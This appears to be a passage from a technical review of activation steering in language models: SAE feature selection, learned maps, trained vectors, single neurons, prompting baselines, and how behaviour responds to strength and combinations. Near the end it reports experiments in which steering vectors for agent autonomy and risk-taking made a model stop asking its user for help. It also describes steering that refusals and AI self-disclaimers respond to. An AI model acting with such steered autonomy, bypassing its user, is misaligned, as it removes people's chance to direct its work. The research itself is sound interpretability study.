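The headline correlation of −0.546 is for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and excludes the two features that never reached the threshold. Excluding such features makes little difference at that layer, but at layer 22 of the smaller model it changes the correlation from −0.22 to −0.51. An experimenter screening new features can't know in advance which will never reach the threshold, so the correlations that include all features are the better guide.

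Geometry somewhat predicts the order of the features, but not the size of the coefficient. On held-out features, a regression on neighbour density and two related measures explained at most 7% of the variance in the logarithm of the coefficient. In two settings, it did worse than always guessing the average. The coarse range of coefficients partly explains this. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, with the smaller dictionary, 87 of the 88 features that reached the threshold did so at a coefficient of 2, 3 or 5, so there was little variation to predict.

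The method did worst in the deepest layers. At layer 24 of Gemma 2 2B, many steered answers became incoherent, and the correlation was no longer statistically significant. The paper attributes this to the scale of the activations, which made the same coefficients about 2.5 times as strong as at layer 22. At layer 36 of Gemma 2 9B, nearly half the features never reached the threshold. Adapting the range of coefficients to each layer might improve both results.

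In Qwen3, the relationship was reversed. Features in crowded regions were more likely to fail, and among the 98 that succeeded, density was unrelated to the coefficient. The paper says that geometry here predicts whether a feature can be steered at all, but someone who followed the rule from Gemma would have favoured the wrong features. The paper suggests that the Qwen SAE's training method is responsible, but the Llama dictionaries used the same method and gave weak negative correlations.

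Refusal was also measured roughly. The team counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I cannot". This rule found 46 of 80 refusals, a recall of 57.5%, when checked against an independent judge on 160 answers. The paper argues that missed refusals make the true relationship look weaker than it is, which holds if the misses are unrelated to geometry. If crowded features tend to produce stock phrases and isolated ones produce politer refusals, the rule would make the crowded features look easier to steer than they are.

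A feature that needs a smaller coefficient isn't necessarily a better choice. The experimenter can usually raise the coefficient for an isolated feature, and a crowded one may cause more of the side effects that Duan tries to predict.

### What each check costs and what it can miss

The checks differ greatly in cost. The times below come from different models and hardware, so they are only a rough guide.

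| Check | Work per feature | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder geometry | Cosines with other decoder directions; no use of the language model | Which behaviour the feature promotes |
| Output score | One steered prediction, about 6 seconds | Effects spread over many words, or on words outside the feature's list |
| Change in token confidence | One steered prediction, plus one unsteered prediction that all features can share | A switch from one word to another of equal probability |
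| Agent's description (Liu, Li and colleagues) | About 760,000 tokens of language-model use | Effects beyond the next token |
| Full steering test (Wang, Hu and colleagues) | About 9 to 14 minutes on two graphics cards | Behaviour on prompts outside the test |

Computing output scores takes six seconds per feature, which comes to half an hour for a shortlist of 300 and about 27 hours for a whole dictionary of 16,384. It therefore makes sense to rank features by a selection statistic first and check only the best. Geometric measures take little enough compute to run on a whole dictionary, and they sometimes predict the required coefficient better than a small steering test. With the larger Gemma 2 2B dictionary, neighbour density had a correlation of −0.44 with the required coefficient, compared with −0.34 for the change in refusals at a coefficient of 1, which takes a steered run for every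 feature.

The output score and the change in token confidence are both poorly suited to behaviours that no single token expresses, such as flattery, careful reasoning or evasion. A prompt such as "In my experience," contains no opinion to flatter, problem to solve or request to refuse. It also contains nothing to copy, so a feature that supports copying could fail both checks and still matter in a longer prompt. The change in token confidence has the advantage of not depending on a list of words, but a feature that makes the next token certain to be a comma gets the same score as one that makes it certain to be a relevant word.

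Both checks also test only amplification. If a feature promotes insults, a high output score shows that adding its direction makes insulting words more likely, but not that subtracting it would make the model polite. The checks don't cover combinations of features either. A vector built from 100 features may work because many small effects add up, even though each feature would fail a threshold by itself.

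For these cases, the experimenter has to run the model on the task itself, as CorrSteer-P does when it steers with each candidate on a validation set. The experimenter can replace a neutral prompt with a few prompts on which the behaviour could occur, and have a judge grade whole answers instead of one predicted token. This takes more compute per feature, but testing only a shortlist keeps the total manageable.

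## How statistical selection compares with gradient training and prompting

Testing a shortlist of features on the task requires a steered run for each one, whereas backpropagation can estimate the effects of all features in a single backward pass. Researchers use gradients to rank SAE features, learn how steering vectors affect generated text, and train steering vectors directly. All of these methods take more compute than comparing averages. Prompting takes almost no compute and still scores highest on AxBench.

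### Ranking features by their influence

Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Input Activations*, propose a method called GradSAE. They define a feature's influence as the fall in the model's score for its own answer when the feature's activation drops to zero. Measuring this directly would take one run per feature, so they approximate it as

gᵢ ≈ aᵢ · ∂p/∂aᵢ

where p is the score and aᵢ the activation. They average the result over the prompt's tokens and keep only features with a positive influence. A feature with an activation of 3 and a slope of 2 has an estimated influence of 6. The estimate is exact if the score rises in a straight line. If the score levels off once the activation reaches 1, the slope at 3 is zero, and the estimate misses whatever the feature contributes.

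One test of GradSAE used Gemma 2 9B and questions about short passages that the model had answered correctly. Zeroing the ten features GradSAE ranked most influential cut the share of exactly correct answers from 100% to 51%, while zeroing the ten with the highest mean activation cut it only to 92%. A steering test replaced a question's top features with those from another question about the same passage, aiming to make the model give the other question's answer. With ten features, this worked 8.0% of the time for GradSAE and 4.6% for selection by mean activation. Using more features made both methods worse.

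Mean activation is a weak baseline because it favours features that are active on all text, so the experiment doesn't show that gradients outperform a statistic that compares two sets of texts. GradSAE also gives every inactive feature an influence of zero, so an experimenter looking for a feature that makes a model mention a bridge would still have to supply text in which that feature is active.

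### Learning what a steering vector does to the text

A gradient describes a tiny change to one prediction. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, instead steer at full strength and use the SAE to measure the text that results. For a given steering vector, they:

1. Add the vector at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and generate 896 continuations of 32 tokens each.
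2. Generate continuations without the vector.
3. Run both sets of text back through the model up to layer 12, encode the activations with the SAE, and average each feature over all tokens.
4. Subtract the unsteered averages from the steered ones. The result, y, has one entry for each of the 16,384 features.

One measured feature is active on months that follow a day, as in "1st of January". Steering with its decoder direction made the model write the digits of years, and the features whose activation rose most included those for the number two and the last digit of a year.

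SAE-Targeted Steering (SAE-TS) uses such measurements to work backwards from a wanted effect to a vector. Chalnev and colleagues measured the effects of 50,000 vectors, all decoder directions from a larger dictionary. They set the strength of each so that the model's prediction loss rose by 0.5. They then fitted a linear map from a steering vector x, scaled to length 1, to its effects:

ŷ = xM + b

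M has one row for each dimension of the residual stream and one column for each feature. The offset b is the part of the predicted effect that is the same for every direction. Gradient descent fits M and b, but the gradients pass only through this linear map, not through the language model. Generating text takes most of the compute. If each of the 50,000 vectors had 896 continuations, the total would be about 1.4 billion tokens.

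To raise feature j, SAE-TS uses

s = M_j/‖M_j‖ − Mb/‖Mb‖

rescaled to length 1. M_j is the column for feature j, and among vectors of a fixed length, the one that points along it has the largest predicted effect on that feature. Subtracting the other term steers away from the changes that steering tends to cause in general.

Suppose a stream has two dimensions and two features. Feature 1 is the target, and feature 2 becomes more active whenever steering garbles the text. The columns of M are (2, 0) and (1, 1), and b = (0, 0.5). Steering along the first column alone, with x = (1, 0), has predicted effects of 2 on the target and 1.5 on the garbling feature. Since Mb = (0.5, 0.5), the formula gives s = (0.38, −0.92), with predicted effects of 0.77 and −0.04. The correction removes more than half of the effect on the target and almost all of the side effect.

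The formula does not limit changes in the other features. Chalnev and colleagues tried using the pseudoinverse of M to find a vector that changes the target feature while keeping the others as close to unchanged as possible, but the average steering score fell from 0.360 to 0.120. They suggest that M already accounts for side effects. A direction that disturbs many features reaches the 0.5 rise in loss at a low strength, so its measured effect on any one feature is small.

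SAE-TS also slightly raised the judge's coherence ratings at moderate strengths, from 0.64 to about 0.71. Steering with the correction term alone had a similar effect, but it put a proper noun in almost every continuation, so the judge may have rated continuations higher for containing names.

### Combining the learned map with statistical selection

In SAE-TS, a person picks the target feature. Feature Guided Activation Additions (FGAA), which Soo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*, built on top of it, picks the targets by statistics:

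1. Compute each feature's difference in mean activation between texts that show the behaviour and texts that don't. The published examples have ten of each.
2. Drop features with a firing rate above 1%, along with those that are most active on the marker that opens every text.
3. Keep the n features with the largest positive differences, where n is between 1 and 8.
4. Put these differences into a target vector t, scale it to sum to 1, and compute s = Mt/‖Mt‖ − Mb/‖Mb‖.

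Soo and colleagues also tried subtracting features that were more active on the contrasting texts, but this often made steering worse. They think this is because texts showing praise have a lot in common, while texts without it can be about anything. For praise, the features to subtract included one for humour and sarcasm and one for possessive pronouns.

One study compared four methods on nine goals, such as praise, anger and London, by having the model continue the phrase "I think", which is unrelated to the goals. A judge model rated behaviour and coherence from 0 to 1, and the score is the product of the two ratings.

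| Method | Features targeted | Direction added | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | None | Difference in activations | 0.220 | 0.273 |
| Single SAE feature | One, chosen by hand | Decoder direction | 0.140 | 0.227 |
| SAE-TS | The same one | From the learned map | 0.365 | 0.347 |
| FGAA | One to eight, chosen by statistics | From the learned map | 0.470 | 0.398 |

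The last three rows show the effects of changing the direction and changing the target features separately. Going from the single feature to SAE-TS keeps the target and changes only the direction, which raises the score by 0.225 in the smaller model and 0.120 in the larger one. Going from SAE-TS to FGAA keeps the map and changes the targets, which raises the score by 0.105 and 0.051. On these goals, finding a better direction for a feature improved the score about twice as much as finding better features.

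Both gains need qualification. The London goal alone accounts for over a quarter of the map's gain in the smaller model, because the London feature's own decoder direction scored almost zero. Soo and colleagues chose n separately for each of the nine goals on which they compared the methods, whereas SAE-TS had no such setting to tune. In the larger model, FGAA was best on only four goals, and the plain mean difference was best on three. The map is also specific to one layer of one model. Soo and colleagues used layer 12 because the only published maps were for that layer of the two Gemma models.

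### Training the vector on examples

ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced with AxBench, learns one direction per concept from 144 examples, without a sparse-autoencoder dictionary. It trains the direction by backpropagating through the frozen language model, with a loss that makes answers containing the concept more likely. The direction also serves as a detector, because its dot product with the residual stream measures how strongly the concept is present. During training, the highest of these values set the strength of the edit.

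RePS, a later method, trains a vector on preferences between two answers to the same instruction, one with the concept and one without. Its loss falls as the vector makes the first answer more likely relative to the second. This objective is closer to what AxBench measures than the likelihood of a single answer is.

### The AxBench standings

AxBench gave its SAE method no training examples. For each concept, it steered with the SAE feature whose automatically written label had supplied the concept. The table shows scores out of 2 at layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B.

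| Method | Trains on the concept by gradient descent | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | No | 1.072 |
| RePS | Yes | 0.624 |
| ReFT-r1 | Yes | 0.401 |
| Gerlach's selection of SAE features | No | 0.351 |
| Difference in means | No | 0.158 |
| SAE feature, best at separating the examples | No | 0.143 |
| SAE feature, matched by label | No | 0.140 |

Labelled examples alone did little for SAEs. Picking the feature that best separated texts with the concept from texts without it raised the score by only 0.003. The fourth row comes from Gerlach (2026), in *Explaining and Steering Large Language Model Behavior via Sparse Autoencoders*, a master's thesis at the University of Cologne. Gerlach's method also starts from contrastive data, but it then checks what each candidate promotes:

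1. Rank the features by scores that combine how often and how strongly they are active, and merge the shortlists from two versions of the score.
2. Use the logit lens to list the tokens that each feature promotes. The average logit of these tokens is the feature's purity.
3. Sort the candidates by purity, and have a language model keep those whose tokens match the concept.
4. Steer with the decoder directions of the features that remain.

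Purity is meant to predict whether a feature will show its effect before the text becomes incoherent. Of two candidate features for joy, one promotes words such as "appreciated" and has a purity of 18.3. Steering with it made the text incoherent before any joy appeared. The other, which promotes "celebration" and related words, has a purity of 100 and produced a coherent story about a victory party.

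SAELogits, the method's website, reports that the selected features included AxBench's original feature for only 31 of the 500 concepts. This suggests that the benchmark's first result reflects the choice of features by their labels more than the contents of the dictionary. The website also reports that, for six emotions, ranking features by firing frequency alone put an average of 25 relevant ones in the top 50, compared with six for magnitude alone and 27.8 for the best combined score. A language model judged relevance from the tokens each feature promotes, so these counts don't measure steering.

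The gap between 0.351 and 0.140 may not be reliable, because the SAE baseline is AxBench's published figure and the comparison assumes that two sets of judge ratings are interchangeable. Arad and colleagues reran those features without filtering and got 0.387, which is higher than the score for Gerlach's method. The order of the middle rows will remain uncertain until someone runs all the methods with the same judge and the same averaging. Prompting and RePS lead by enough that their rankings are more certain.

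Gerlach's emotion tests include newly run baselines, and statistical selection scored highest only when Gerlach tuned the steering strength for each emotion. With that tuning, the selected features scored 0.702, compared with 0.606 for the mean difference at the same layer and 0.688 for mean differences added at every layer. With one strength for all six emotions, the selected features fell to 0.624, while the all-layer mean differences fell only to 0.672.

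### Features with supervised labels

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen reported SAE scores close to AxBench's score for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small matrices added to the model's weights. To match features to Stack Exchange tags such as "baseball", they compute the share of each post's tokens on which a feature is active. If the share exceeds a threshold, the feature predicts that the post has the tag. They compare these predictions with the real tags using

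F = 2TP / (2TP + w·FP + FN)

where TP, FP and FN count the true positives, false positives and false negatives. The threshold is the one that gives the highest F. The weight w corrects for how common the tag is, and the settings they chose make false positives expensive. For a tag on 1% of posts, w is about 10. A feature therefore scores well if it is active on a large share of the tokens in posts about the topic, and it can miss posts that mention the topic only briefly.

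The procedure needs at least 50 posts with each tag, plus a large collection of posts without it. That is as much labelled data as ReFT-r1 uses, so the result doesn't show that unsupervised features can compete with fine-tuning. However, one collection labels many features at once, and for most of the eleven forums the whole experiment ran within 24 hours on a single node of Nvidia H100 processors.

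The comparison with LoRA favours the SAE in several ways. Jørgensen and Hansen kept the 50 best matches between features and tags in each forum, so they tested the SAE only on the concepts its features matched best. A user who wants a particular behaviour can't select concepts this way. Jørgensen and Hansen also tuned the strength for each feature, and they took the LoRA score from AxBench instead of training LoRA on the new tags. Prompting scored higher on these tags than on AxBench's labels, probably because "baseball" is a simpler instruction than a typical automatic label, and LoRA might have scored higher on them too. When they tried to repeat the result on Llama 3.1 8B, the steering was poor.

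The comparison with unsupervised selection is also uneven, because it uses the 50 best-matched features but 100 random ones. However, the matched features beat the random ones even with their original labels, so supervision improved the choice of features as well as their labels.

Some scores are probably too low because the judge missed output that was related to a feature's label but didn't name it. A feature labelled "training" made the model draw a house out of the word "hypertrophy", a term for muscle growth, and the judge gave it no credit for the concept. A feature labelled "spain" made the model write a code comment in Spanish and also scored zero. Errors like these would affect any steering method that produces this kind of output.

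### Single neurons

Steering may not require a dictionary. Each neuron in a transformer's feed-forward layers multiplies a fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream. That vector is part of the model's weights, and an experimenter can steer with it just as with a decoder direction. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested this in open-weight models as part of Anthropic's Fellows programme. They used a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons without labelled examples, based on the passages that activate each neuron most, automated descriptions, and a readout of what the neurons' output vectors contribute.

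They found that these neurons steer about as well as trained methods. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. SAE features often have the opposite problem, detecting a concept well but steering it badly. One likely reason for the difference is that these neurons were chosen partly by their outputs.

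Researchers turned to SAEs largely because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, the companion study by Shone and Dunlap, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with SAE features.

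Interpreting a neuron still takes care. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B pushes the model toward the name "John" in prompts about the password cracker John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel, but its automated description doesn't mention John. Its activation is also negative in these cases, so it adds the negative of its output vector. Adding the vector with a positive coefficient would therefore push the model away from "John".

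### What each approach requires

| Approach | Examples per behaviour | Work for each new behaviour | One-off preparation | Readable parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | None | Write a prompt | None | The prompt itself |
| Difference in means | Two contrasting sets | Forward passes | None | None |
| SAE features chosen by statistics | Two contrasting sets | Forward passes, ranking and checks | Train an SAE | The selected features |
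| FGAA | About ten texts per set | Forward passes and one matrix product | Train an SAE and a map for the layer | The targeted features |
| ReFT-r1 | 144 | Backpropagation through the model | None | None |
| Single neurons | None | Search descriptions and outputs | Describe the neurons | The selected neurons |

Gradient training makes sense when performance matters most and the experimenter has examples of the desired answers. RePS scored 78% higher than Gerlach's selection, and a trained vector can point in a direction that no dictionary entry covers. But nobody can tell what else a trained vector does without testing it. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers towards four different tasks at four different strengths. Hewitt built this vector deliberately, so ordinary training may rarely produce one like it, but a test at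 only one strength would have missed three of its four effects.

The main advantage of statistical selection is that the experimenter can edit the list of selected features. Gerlach built a vector for positive sentiment from Yelp reviews, many of which are about restaurants. Steered with the plain mean difference, the model wrote a letter thanking the user's parents for "delicious home cooked meals" and began an essay on a meaningful life with a recipe. Removing the food features before steering gave positive text without the references to food. These are selected examples, with no count of how often the problem occurred, but neither a mean difference nor a trained vector has a list of features to edit. FGAA also lets the experimenter edit its target features, although the vector that the map produces may affect features that are not on the list.

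For a single topic or tone, neurons may offer much of the same benefit as SAE features without the need to train a dictionary. SAEs have the advantage for behaviours that a person can demonstrate but not easily describe, because statistical selection can work from examples, whereas the neuron search starts from a description.

### When a prompt is enough

In AxBench's prompting baseline, GPT-4o-mini writes an instruction to include the concept, and the experimenter puts it before the user's request. At layer 31, this baseline scored 1.7 times as high as RePS and three times as high as Gerlach's selection. There is little reason to steer if the experimenter controls the prompt and an instruction-tuned model can follow a plain description of the wanted behaviour.

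Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" to the model, and in some of their outputs the steered topic appears where it doesn't belong. When they asked a model steered with a China feature for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, it recommended the Forbidden City. A model steered with an alcohol feature correctly translated "good evening" into French, then advised the user to drink responsibly. Steering applies a constant edit that pushes the model toward the topic at every token, whereas a prompted model can leave the topic out where it doesn't fit.

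Prompting is weaker when the model doesn't treat the prompt as an instruction. Base models, such as those Chalnev and colleagues steered, aren't trained to follow instructions. Even instruction-tuned models fail to follow some of them. Gemma 2 9B usually failed to write a "scope" question when asked, though steering with DESSIRT could make it write one. Prompted models also kept answering questions about long English passages in English instead of the requested language. Trying a prompt first was an easy way to find both failures.

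Steering with an SAE feature is also useful for learning what that feature does, even when a prompt steers the model better. A prompt about baseball shows that a model can write about baseball, but not which activations are responsible.

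## How behaviour responds to strength, combination and context

Unlike a prompt, a steering vector has a coefficient that sets its strength, but behaviour seldom changes in proportion to it. As the coefficient rises, there is usually no visible effect at first, then the wanted change appears, and then the text becomes repetitive or incoherent. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tried coefficients from 1 to 20 on various personas. Trait expression peaked at low to moderate coefficients and then declined, while the answers' coherence and relevance fell throughout the range. Only a minority of traits, such as formatting and style, benefited from stronger steering.

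A model with two candidates for the next word is enough to produce this pattern. Suppose "the" has a logit of 6 and "bridge" has a logit of 0, and each unit of λ adds 1 to the logit of "bridge". The probability of "bridge" is then 1/(1 + e^(6−λ)).

| λ | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "bridge" | 0.2% | 1.8% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |

The first two units of λ barely change how often the model writes "bridge", and the middle four take the word from rare to common. At λ = 10, the model writes "bridge" almost every time, even straight after "bridge", because the edit is the same at every token. Experimenters still choose coefficients by trial and error, so *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) develops a fuller theory of how strength changes next-token probabilities.

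Later layers also dampen the effect of small edits. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) pushed activations at an early layer and measured the resulting change near the end of the model. That change stayed small until the push reached a certain size, a pattern called an activation plateau.

### Right language, worse translation

A coefficient high enough to produce the wanted behaviour can still make the text worse. In *Evaluating the Impact of SAE-based Language Steering on LLM Performance*, Zwirner, Hu and colleagues (2026) steered three base models towards German, Spanish, French, Japanese or Chinese. They scored each feature by its activation on sentences in the target language minus its average activation on the same sentences in five other languages. They then added one feature's decoder direction, using its score as the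 coefficient. They prompted the models to translate an English sentence but did not name the target language.

The table shows averages over the five languages. The prompting baseline named the language.

| Model | Steering, right language | Steering, BLEU | Prompting, right language | Prompting, BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 95.8% | 9.1 | 98.4% | 30.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 91.4% | 11.7 | 96.8% | 34.8 |
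| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.6% | 14.8 | 94.8% | 30.7 |

Steering produced the right language about 92% of the time, close to the rate for prompting, but its BLEU scores were just over a third as high. According to Zwirner and colleagues, most of the steered translations were largely correct, but the model then kept writing meaningless text, which lowers BLEU. The steering results are somewhat inflated, because the team tried the top three features in every layer and reported the one that did best on this same task for each language.

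In Llama, halving the coefficient sharply reduced both language accuracy and BLEU. Raising it by half increased language accuracy substantially but BLEU only slightly.

Steering did better than prompting when Llama had to answer questions about English passages in German, Spanish or Chinese. Llama used the right language in 67% of answers with steering, 28% with prompting and 92% with both. The share of answers that were both correct and in the right language followed the same order, at 39%, 19% and 60%. Among answers in the right language, accuracy was 4 to 7 percentage points lower with steering than with prompting. That gap may be noise, since prompting produced only 20 to 36 such answers per language.

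### When a label describes only part of the range

Testing a feature at one coefficient shows only one point on its response curve. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen instead use a steering grid, which varies both the coefficient and whether they add a single feature, a joint set of three features, or a random direction matched in size. They built the grid around questions such as "What's a question that fascinates you?", which small chat models tend to answer with a narrow set of words. In Qwen3 1.7B, these are mostly philosophical terms such as "consciousness".

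Three Qwen features illustrate the ways behaviour can respond. The table shows the share of answers that contained philosophical words for the first two features, and the share that contained a disclaimer such as "as an AI" for the third.

| Feature's label | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans creating art | 0% | 10% | 50% | 99% | 92% |
| Metaphysical questions | 3% | 18% | 49% | 51% | 1% |
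| AI self-disclaimer | 3% | 73% | 88% | 34% | 0% |

The first response is gradual. The apparent reversal in the second at +1000 is a breakdown, since 89% of the outputs there were word loops or nonsense.

The third feature got its label because it is most active on text such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". At +500, the model adopted a contemplative voice and told a user who asked whether it was sentient that it was "deep in contemplation and introspection". If the label described the feature's effect, amplifying it should have produced at least as many disclaimers as before. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that a label can describe when a feature is active without describing what it does when amplified.

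This example has two weaknesses. Only 12 of the 96 answers at +500 were free of repeated phrases and had a reasonably varied vocabulary, so most of the contemplative text was already breaking down. The label also summarised the feature's activating texts poorly. Two language-model labellers were given samples of those texts without their source; both described introspection, and neither mentioned disclaimers. A better label would have come closer to predicting the contemplative voice.

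A similar feature in Gemma 2 2B gave more coherent results. At a coefficient of −200, the share of answers written in a collective "we" voice rose from 6% to 100%, with normal vocabulary and little repetition. The share with disclaimers fell from 97% to 61%, so most answers still contained disclaimers alongside the "we" voice. The drop in disclaimers was expected from the feature's label, but the "we" voice was not.

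To see how common such switches are, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened the 50 highest-ranked Qwen features at five coefficients, generating 12,000 answers. They classed the response to 38 features as gradual or flat and to 11 as a breakdown. Their rule flagged the remaining feature as a switch, but its amplified outputs were strings of words separated by commas, so they confirmed no switches.

The rule for detecting switches can miss them, so these counts don't establish that switches are rare. It required a drop in the nouns typical of a feature's activating texts, so it missed the disclaimer feature, which made those nouns more common. It also required the new text to be fairly predictable to the unsteered model, a test that repetitive text passes easily but that may exclude a coherent change of voice. In Qwen, coefficients large enough to change the voice also made the text repetitive,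 so there may have been no clean switches to find.

The standard check for broken text is also too lenient. It flags very short outputs, a word repeated six times in a row, or a long run of one character. It flagged none of the disclaimer feature's outputs at +500, although their vocabulary was less than half as varied as normal.

### Joint sets and random directions of the same size

The joint set in Qwen combined the disclaimer feature with one for philosophy of mind and one for wonder. Subtracting any one of them at a coefficient of 500 left a soup recipe intact. Subtracting all three at 500 sometimes produced a recipe that kept its layout but had garbled contents, with lines such as "Level: Beginner (Vc. 100+)".

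To allow for the joint set's larger size, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen compared edits that changed the residual stream's norm and direction by similar amounts. Invented codes like the one in the recipe appeared in 7 of 72 outputs with the joint set, 1 of 90 with a single feature and 6 of 2,400 with random directions. Five other three-feature sets, matched in size, produced none in 360 outputs. The effect therefore seems specific to these features, although it was uncommon even with the joint set.

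The comparison is less consistent for broken text in general. The table shows the share of outputs that the standard check flagged at matched sizes.

| Model and sign | Joint set | Single feature | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, negative | 4.2% | 4.4% | 8.5% |
| Gemma, negative | 2.8% | – | 5.0% |
| Gemma, positive | 58.3% | – | 1.7% |
| Llama, negative | 20.8% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Llama, positive | 0% | 0% | 2.5% |

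According to the paper's abstract, feature directions damage unrelated tasks on all three models, while random directions do not. The large differences in the table support this for positive steering in Gemma and negative steering in Llama. In the other three rows, random directions broke slightly more outputs, so an experimenter who tested only one sign could reach the opposite conclusion. In the last row, however, the features reduced vocabulary variety more than random directions did. It fell to 42% of normal with the joint set and 79% with one feature, compared with 94% with random directions.

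Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim compared types of direction more systematically. They rotated the activation at layer 2 towards a chosen direction while keeping its norm fixed, and recorded the angle at which the change near the end of the model passed a threshold. They then repeated this with mixtures of two directions. If x and y are the amounts of each direction at the threshold, and x₁ and y₁ are the amounts needed when each is used alone, the results fit the curve

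(x/x₁)^p + (y/y₁)^p = 1

With p = 2, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions reaches the threshold at the same total size as either one alone, so neither direction is special. With a larger p, the mixture needs a larger total size to reach the threshold, which suggests that the model responds specially to the individual directions.

Contrastive directions, such as the mean difference between "he" and "she" sentences, gave a p of about 2.3 across six models. SAE decoder directions gave a smaller value, still above 2, and random directions gave about 2. The differences are modest in practice. At p = 2.3, a mixture of two equally sensitive directions has to be only about 5% larger than at p = 2 (a factor of 2^(1/2 − 1/p)). The SAE result comes from one layer of Gemma 2 9B and from the 33 features most active on ordinary web text, which may differ from features chosen for a behaviour.

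The model responds much more strongly to some directions than to others. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured the effect on next-token probabilities, the strongest response was up to about 70 times the weakest. Edits of the same size can therefore have very different effects, which is one reason the smallest effective coefficient differs between features.

### Whether directions add and scale

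Building a vector from several features and multiplying it by a coefficient relies on the assumptions that adding two directions produces both effects and that a larger multiple of a direction produces more of the same effect. In November 2026, Hewitt published counterexamples to both.

The first experiment used the vector described earlier, which steers towards a different task at each of four strengths, such as writing with negative sentiment at one of them. In the second experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steered towards a different task. Their sum steered towards an unrelated third task.

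Neither result is mysterious in a network with thresholds. Let x and y be the amounts of two vectors in the residual stream, and let relu(z) equal z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose later layers compute three outputs:

- task 1 = relu(x − y)
- task 2 = relu(y − x)
- task 3 = relu(x + y − 1)

Adding only the first vector, with x = 1 and y = 0, gives (1, 0, 0). Adding only the second gives (0, 1, 0). Adding both gives (0, 0, 1), so the first two effects disappear and the third appears. Increasing the strength of one vector can also make an effect appear and then disappear. The function relu(x − 1) − 2relu(x − 2) + relu(x − 3) is zero at x = 1, rises to 1 at x = 2 and is zero again from x = 3 onwards. A second task could have a similar peak at x = 4.

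Hewitt optimised all these vectors to behave this way, so the experiments don't show how common such directions are. A search over all possible vectors can find unusual combinations that an average over texts would be unlikely to produce, so SAE features selected by statistics may add and scale better. Hewitt rejects the idea that SAE directions or mean differences are more natural than trained vectors, noting that trained vectors often steer better. That is a fair objection to treating SAE directions as the model's true units, but it doesn't establish how often a selected feature will add or scale poorly.

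Adding directions together sometimes works. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim combined a direction for low wealth with one for female gender, and the model's continuations were both about poverty and coded as feminine. The experimenter still has to balance the vectors being added. *ORBIT* (2026), which introduces a method for steering several traits at once, reports that the lengths of trait vectors vary greatly between layers, so the longest vector can dominate the sum, and which trait dominates may change from layer to layer.

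For selected features, then, additivity and scaling are approximations to test at the strengths and in the combinations that the experimenter will use.

### Five vectors and one shared behaviour

Vectors can also have overlapping effects when their directions barely overlap. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (Yap, 2026) studied Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, a model with 35 billion parameters that uses about 3 billion for each token. Yap built vectors for five traits of an AI agent: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk-taking and deference. For each trait, Yap fitted a linear probe to the SAE's feature activations and used the probe's weights to combine the decoder directions. The model then attempted 50 tasks in which it could search the web, run code, handle files or ask the user for help.

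All five vectors made the model less likely to ask the user for help, even though the highest cosine between any two of them was 0.086. The table shows how each vector changed four measures at a strength of 2, in standard deviations.

| Vector added | Autonomy | Tool use | Persistence | Risk-taking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| Tool use | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.45 |
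| Persistence | 1.29 | 0.25 | −0.52 | 0.47 |
| Risk-taking | 1.29 | 0.26 | −0.49 | 0.40 |
| Deference | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.65 |

No vector had its largest effect on its own trait alone, and the persistence vector made the model less persistent. Yap concludes that all five vectors mainly control a single "agency axis" that runs from acting independently to deferring to the user.

The autonomy column exaggerates this overlap. A run counts as autonomous if the model never asks the user anything, even if it does nothing. The two vectors with the highest autonomy scores, persistence and risk-taking, mostly stopped the model from asking questions, without leading it to take other actions instead. The table omits the deference measure, which is the reverse of autonomy. The tool-use column is more informative because it counts actions other than asking, and only three vectors had a clear effect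 on tool use.

Those three vectors also led to different actions. With the autonomy vector, 48% of the model's tool calls ran code, compared with none before steering. With the tool-use vector at a strength of 3, 88% of tool calls were web searches. The cosines are also less striking than they look, because most of the vectors act at different layers. Only the tool-use and risk-taking vectors share a layer, and they had different effects.

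The vectors also responded differently to strength. With the autonomy vector, the average number of actions other than asking rose from 0.30 per task to 2.10 at a strength of 2, stayed near that level at 3 and fell to zero at 5. With the tool-use vector, the share of tasks in which the model used no tools rose from 38% to 58% at a strength of 2 but dropped to 26% at 3, so an experimenter who stopped at 2 might have abandoned the vector.

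Better evidence that perpendicular vectors can have the same effect comes from a much smaller model, Qwen1.5 1.8B Chat, whose residual stream has 2,048 dimensions. The forum post *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors* describes hundreds of mutually perpendicular vectors that each make this model write code. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that large families of different vectors produce indistinguishable behaviour.

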